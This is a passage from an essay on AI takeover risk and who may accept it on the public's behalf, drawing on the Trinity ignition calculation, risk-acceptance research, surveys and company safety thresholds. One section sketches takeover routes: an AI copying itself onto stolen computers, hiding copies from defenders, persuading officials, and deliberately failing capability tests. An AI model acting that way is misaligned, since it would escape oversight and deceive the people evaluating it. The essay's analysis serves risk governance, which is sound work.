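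Experience with hydrogen bombs gave an independent reason for confidence. In 1942 the Berkeley group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but Bethe told Horgan that this turned out to be very difficult. Weapons designers struggled for years to ignite deuterium, the best fuel available. Nitrogen is far harder to ignite because its nuclei repel each other much more strongly, so a bomb was very unlikely to ignite it by accident.

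In July 1945 the physicists did not yet have this experience or the Oak Ridge measurements. They understood the repulsion between nuclei well, their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, and the bomb was too weak to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of many millions. Almost all the remaining risk came from the chance that the argument was wrong, which nobody appears to have estimated. The calculation was reliable enough to conclude that ignition at Trinity was very unlikely, but the later evidence supports Bethe's claim that it was "simply impossible" better than the evidence available at the time did.

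### The calculation as a precedent

Des Browne was therefore broadly right to contrast AI with the 1945 test, which went ahead on the basis of a reassuring calculation. Teller also raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition three years before the test, when the project could still have changed course, and his colleagues took it seriously enough to investigate.

The way they reached a decision is a poorer model, because AI Impacts concludes that probably only a few scientists and government officials assessed the risk and decided what to do about it, in wartime secrecy. Officials in Washington heard of the danger, though apparently by accident. One of the scientists complained that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", after which people there kept noticing it and sending the question back.

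Outsiders could read about the idea before Buck's article, because Bethe discussed it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, eight months after Trinity. But the detailed report remained classified until 1979, so independent physicists could not check its assumptions for 33 years. Two of its three authors had also worked on the wartime calculations, so they were checking their own conclusions, and one of them, Teller, was the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Neither fact makes their physics wrong.

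Kent recommends that in future cases people first agree on an acceptable risk and then do the research well before the experiment, with experts who have no stake in the experiment joining the debate. The only reported limit at Trinity was Compton's, which became public fourteen years after the test. If the calculations had left a noticeable chance of disaster, the project would have had no agreed way to decide whether that chance was too high.

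### What a similar calculation for AI would need

To make a calculation for AI like the one from 1946, researchers would have to describe a process by which AI could take over, identify what drives it and what stops it, and show that what stops it is stronger even on the worst assumptions. They would not have to produce a probability.

A rough version of this calculation might be possible for one feared process, in which an AI system copies itself onto stolen computers faster than defenders can remove the copies. If each copy makes *a* new copies a day on average, and defenders delete a share *d* of all copies each day, the number of copies can keep growing only if *a* is greater than *d*. The ratio *d* ÷ *a* would then work like the safety factor. If each copy made one new copy every ten days and defenders removed a fifth of all copies each day, the ratio would be 2 and the outbreak would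 die out.

The worst case for *a* and *d* is hard to find. The physicists could use the size of a nitrogen nucleus to estimate the highest rate of fusion before anyone had measured the rate. No comparable principle limits how quickly a very capable AI could find vulnerable computers. An AI could also respond to efforts to stop it, which nitrogen can't do, by learning which copies defenders find and hiding the rest. A ratio measured with today's models might fall below 1 for their successors, or for the same model once it changed its behaviour.

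Copying is also only one route to takeover. An AI might persuade officials to give it authority, or gain control gradually as companies and governments come to depend on it. The argument in the 1946 report covered the obvious danger and left a remote exception, a "less simple mode of burning." Nobody has a list of routes to AI takeover complete enough to treat the unlisted ones as remote.

Developers have a better chance of copying the other part of the physicists' argument, that the bomb was far too weak to ignite the atmosphere. A company can test whether a model can break into computers, run for long periods without help or hide what it is doing. If the model fails badly at abilities that every plausible route to takeover requires, the company has good reason to think that this model can't take over, even without knowing how a stronger one would behave. Companies do something similar with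 capability thresholds. To match the physicists' case, the company would also need to know how far the model is from the dangerous level and show that it was not deliberately failing the tests.

The argument that a model is too weak to take over also stops holding as models improve. Between Trinity and Tsar Bomba, yields rose about 2,500-fold, from 20 kilotons to 50 megatons, yet even the largest bomb had only about 1/500 of the energy the report estimated was necessary to heat the sphere of air. AI developers have no comparable measure of how far their systems are from being capable of takeover, and they aim to build systems much more capable than today's. Once a system has the capabilities a takeover requires, its developers need an argument that something would stop it.

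## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

Even when there is a good argument that something would stop a dangerous AI, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. A solo climber can decide alone how much risk to accept, because nobody else will fall. A company that builds a system capable of takeover makes that decision for eight billion people, few of whom know it is being made.

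### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much it matters whether people choose a risk. His method, known as revealed preferences, treats past behaviour as evidence of what people accept. For activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit in dollars per person.

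*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists Starr's main findings. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. The risk they accepted rose with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr's famous factor of a thousand depended on very little data. His curve for involuntary risks had four points, and he had no measure of benefit for one of them, natural hazards. Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted new curves to the remaining data. They found that the accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8th power for voluntary ones. The ratio between the two curves therefore changes by a factor of about 16,000 (10^(6 − 1.8)) with each tenfold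 increase in benefit, and at some point the curves cross. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about control and about being able to avoid a danger, but thought any numerical ratio based on Starr's data was speculative.

They also doubted that accident records can show how much risk people accept. The records measure how dangerous an activity was, but people decide according to how dangerous they believe it is. Nor can the records show what people would have chosen with better information or more money. There are no such records for AI takeover, so nobody can infer from past behaviour how much of this risk people accept.

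Regulators allow higher risks for people who have some choice, though the difference is much smaller than Starr's factor. HSE's upper limit for workers, who have at least some choice about their jobs, is ten times its limit for the public.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Some participants rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death. All of them then judged how much safer or riskier each would have to be to reach an acceptable level of risk, and rated its risk on nine scales, including how voluntary, new, controllable and catastrophic it was.

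The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, so past behaviour had not shown what they considered acceptable. Whether a risk was chosen mattered to them, but it was only one of several related characteristics. The nine scales largely reduced to how much people dread a risk and how unfamiliar or poorly understood it is.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online with 83 Americans. People ranked the risks in almost the same order as 35 years earlier, but dread had become more important, and it now depended more on whether people could choose or control the risk. Participants wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, while they would have tolerated slightly more risk from commercial flying. But they also wanted skiing, which people choose freely, to be between 7 and 12 times safer. With so small a sample, these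 figures are too erratic to replace Starr's factor.

An AI takeover would probably score near the extreme on most of the nine scales, because people can't choose or control the risk, it is new and poorly understood, and it could kill everyone at once. People would therefore probably tolerate less risk from it than from familiar dangers. How they would react doesn't settle whether anyone is entitled to impose the risk on them.

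### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks the usual calculation of total costs and benefits leaves out the relation between the person who creates a risk and the person exposed to it. In such a calculation, a large gain to one person can outweigh a danger to another who gains nothing. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts instead from everyone's right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden only for a good enough reason.

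If the right were absolute, every person would have a veto over everyone else's actions. A single pedestrian could forbid all driving, since every car slightly endangers anyone who walks near a road. Hansson therefore considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The pedestrian benefits from ambulances and delivery vans and may also drive, and so has a reason to accept other people's driving.

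By this test, a company that wants to justify a risk of takeover has to show that each person exposed can expect to gain and that the exchange is fair, not just that the total benefits outweigh the risk. A subsistence farmer would face the same chance of extinction as the company's shareholders, but would own no shares and might wait decades for the medicines it promised. In Jones's model, poorer people have reason to accept a higher risk than richer people because extra consumption is worth more to them, but only if the growth reaches them. An eighty-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing may also have good reason to accept odds that the parents of a newborn would refuse on the child's behalf.

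An imposed risk is also harder to make fair when it falls on everyone. The neighbours of a chemical plant can move away, and its owner can pay them for the danger or compensate their families after an accident. Nobody can move away from an AI takeover, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a developer could offer payment only in advance.

Nobody could obtain the actual consent of eight billion people, and requiring it would give each of them a veto over pausing AI development as well as over continuing it. Someone dying of a disease that advanced AI might cure could object to a pause as strongly as a healthy person objects to continuing. But an AI company that continues would expose the healthy person to a new danger, while a pause would leave the patient with a disease the company did not cause. Law and everyday morality usually put avoiding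 harm ahead of providing benefits. People who think only the number of lives matters, as in Bostrom's calculation for those now alive, would reject this distinction.

If unanimous consent is impossible, the nearest substitute is a procedure that people have reason to consider fair, even when the decision goes against them. Such a procedure would need a way to find out what risk people are willing to bear.

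### What the public says it would accept

Most surveys about AI risk ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, which doesn't show how much risk they would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents for the chance of extinction "in the next decade or two". It also asked whether society should speed up AI progress, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely, and whether companies, governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks. Someone could answer all these questions without revealing whether they would accept a risk of one percent or one in a million.

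An Australian survey from 2025 comes closer. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these answers from 933 people:

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety of AI compared with commercial aviation | 94% expected AI to be at least as safe |
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would not accept it |
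| A ten-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A fifty-year delay | A majority would support it |

The answers about a one percent risk are the most informative, because the question specified both the benefit and the risk. Respondents also accepted far less risk than Bostrom's calculation based on life expectancy would justify. He calculates that 20 extra years of life would justify up to a one in three chance of extinction. Half of the Australians rejected a one percent chance, even when the benefits also included a solution to climate change.

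This doesn't establish one percent as the public's limit. Half of the respondents did not refuse the offer, and those who did might also have refused a much smaller risk. The question about a ten-year delay, as Noetel describes it, includes the reduction in risk but not what people would lose by waiting, such as earlier cures. Supporting the delay also doesn't mean accepting the 0.5 percent risk that remains. Many people may barely distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance on a first reading.

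The headline multiple of 4,000 does not measure public opinion either. Noetel compares the danger from AI to five Dreamliner crashes a day. At about 300 people per aircraft, that is roughly 550,000 deaths a year, against about 150 on commercial flights, so the ratio is close to 4,000. The AI figure comes from experts' forecasts. The respondents' only contribution to the ratio was their wish for AI to be as safe as flying, which a person can hold without knowing how safe flying is.

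People's views on this subject can also change quickly. The Harvard event whose audience gave such high estimates of AI risk consisted of about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after it. The median estimate rose from the 40–60 percent bracket to 60–80 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study. If an hour can change people's estimates of the danger this much, it might also change how much danger they would accept.

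None of these surveys is a sound basis for a numerical limit. The Australian results are reasonable evidence that many people want much more caution than companies now show, but they come from one country and a few hypothetical questions. A better method would be to give a random sample of people several days to hear opposing experts, explain the downsides of delay as clearly as the risks, and test whether the answers change when the question uses one in a thousand instead of one percent.

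### Who decided in other fields

Elected legislatures created the regulators for reactors and aircraft, gave them legal powers and can change their instructions. The public also has some part in setting the limits. The NRC invited comments on its safety goals before adopting them. HSE wrote its document on tolerable risk because the head of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor had recommended that it publish guidelines for public discussion.

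Regulators with that authority have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Each country can keep its own limit because most of the danger stays within its borders. An AI takeover would affect the Swiss as much as anyone, so their risk would depend on the most permissive country with a capable developer.

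Even for reactors, one country's approval does not cover everyone at risk. Fallout from Chernobyl reached farms in Britain and Scandinavia, whose people had no say in how the Soviet Union designed its power stations. With AI, almost everyone would be exposed to a risk they had no say in. American voters could authorise their government to accept a risk for Americans, but they have no obvious right to accept it for the other 96 percent of humanity.

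In the 1970s, biologists decided for themselves which risks to accept from combining the DNA of different organisms. After a pause on such experiments, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to match the precautions to the suspected danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy praised their concern but objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Participants also said little about biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes.

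Public bodies soon took over part of the decision. The National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 for the research it funded. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents from outside the field. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions. The council enacted the recommendations in 1977. The board's work suggests that people without technical training can reach a careful decision about an unfamiliar risk if they have enough time and can question experts who disagree.

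The scientists at Asilomar had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, much of the research depended on public money, and few companies had invested in it. They could stop without fearing that a commercial rival would overtake them.

Nobody has authority over messages to extraterrestrials. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, protested that any civilisation that received such a message might be hostile. Other groups have since sent messages to much closer stars. In 2015 a group of scientists and others, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more, but another group transmitted in 2017. A voluntary protocol asks astronomers to consult internationally before they reply to a signal from space, but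 no treaty prevents anyone from sending a message unprompted.

When many groups can each act alone, the most optimistic group effectively decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose that an action is in fact too dangerous, and that each of ten groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

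1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Suppose ten groups could each take a harmful action alone, and each independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one of them does is about two in three. AI companies are in a similar position, and competition makes it worse, because a company that sees a rival proceed has more reason to proceed too.

### Who sets limits for AI now

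AI companies mostly set their own limits, in the form of capability thresholds. Governments have added thresholds for the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very rough guide to danger, useful only for choosing which models to examine more closely.

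A company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. It would first state the highest risk it accepts, then work out how a model's ability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. For example, suppose the limit for a mass-casualty biological attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a hundred groups a year would attempt one. The limit allows each group a 1 in a million chance of success. A model that would raise their chances above that level crosses the capability threshold, and the company must add safeguards before releasing it. Unless the company states the risk it accepts, nobody can tell how much risk its capability threshold allows.

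At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A company could therefore keep the promise without stating a probability and decide for itself what "adequately" meant.

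The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring developers who sign it to explain how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Loss of control is one of the risks they must assess. They have to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin. They must define these tiers in terms of the model's abilities, but estimates of risk are optional. If a risk is unacceptable, they must take measures to make it acceptable before they proceed. Public officials can now examine a company's reasoning, but the company still proposes the criteria, and the code contains no figure like the NRC's 1 in 10,000 for core damage.

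Experts have not agreed on what the figures should be. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their paper on open problems that established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. They also note that most AI-specific standards predate the current general-purpose systems and mainly address narrower ones. They leave solving these problems to companies, regulators, standards bodies and researchers.

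Outside reviewers have tried to compare the companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades safety frameworks and existential safety separately, so a company can't earn a good grade in both just by publishing a detailed framework. In another assessment, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

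Companies can also loosen limits they set themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's limit depend partly on its least careful competitor, whereas no reactor operator could relax its safety requirements because a neighbouring plant had done so.

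Limits could instead apply to every leading developer. Companies might agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They would need a common yardstick for ability. One simple candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

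exp[−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable. Companies could stay within it and still build more dangerous models by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error. This training can make a model much better at hacking or long projects without making it better at predicting text.

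A better measure of ability would still produce a capability threshold, and someone would have to judge whether the safeguards at each level were adequate. If the companies judged this together, they would avoid some of the pressure to race, but the people who profit from going ahead would still make the decision.

### Whether to state a number

One argument against a numerical limit for AI is that it would encourage people to invent figures to meet it. If a company may proceed only when the risk of takeover is below 1 in 100,000, its staff will be under pressure to produce an estimate of 1 in 200,000, and the evidence is too weak for anyone to prove them wrong. NASA's managers stated a risk for the space shuttle that was a thousand times lower than the engineers' estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies could exploit the uncertainty in this way, and that a number would make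 the result look more credible.

Officials who see that a system has met its numerical limit may also stop looking for dangers that the estimate left out. A company could treat the limit as permission to take all the risk below it, though a duty like ALARP would prevent that. The company could also manipulate what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts only the risk a new model adds to existing risk. If the rule lets the company assume that its rivals will soon release equally dangerous models, it can claim that its own model adds almost no risk. Its rivals can claim the same, and together they can create a large risk while each stays within its limit.

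These are good reasons not to let a company calculate its own risk and proceed automatically if the result is low enough. Koessler and colleagues propose several safeguards. Separate assessors could estimate each step on the path to a disaster, so that no one person controls the total. Regulators could check the estimates or make their own. A result above the limit could trigger outside tests or require the company to notify a regulator with the power to stop it, while a result below the limit would count only as one piece of evidence in the company's favour.

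The main reply to the critics is that companies already accept some risk whenever they train or release a model, whether or not they state it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system, accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. If such a weapon would kill a million people, the company has accepted a hundred expected deaths. If the company leaves this figure out of its policy, the people who might die can't challenge the decision.

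Stating a limit in advance also makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to find the model's risk tolerable. If it had published a limit of 1 in 10,000, and its own researchers then estimated the risk at 1 in 50, it would have to stop, dispute the estimate or openly change the limit.

Outsiders can sometimes use Starr's method to infer an unstated limit. If a company's leaders believe their next system carries a two percent risk of takeover and they build it anyway, they have accepted a risk of at least two percent. They might reply that a rival would otherwise build a similar system, so most of this risk would exist without them. In that case, they could state how much risk they think they add and the most they would be willing to add.

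Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but think companies should start experimenting with thresholds now. A company's threshold would have no democratic authority and might be badly wrong. But if the company published it, a legislature could compare it with the limits for other industries and require a stricter one.
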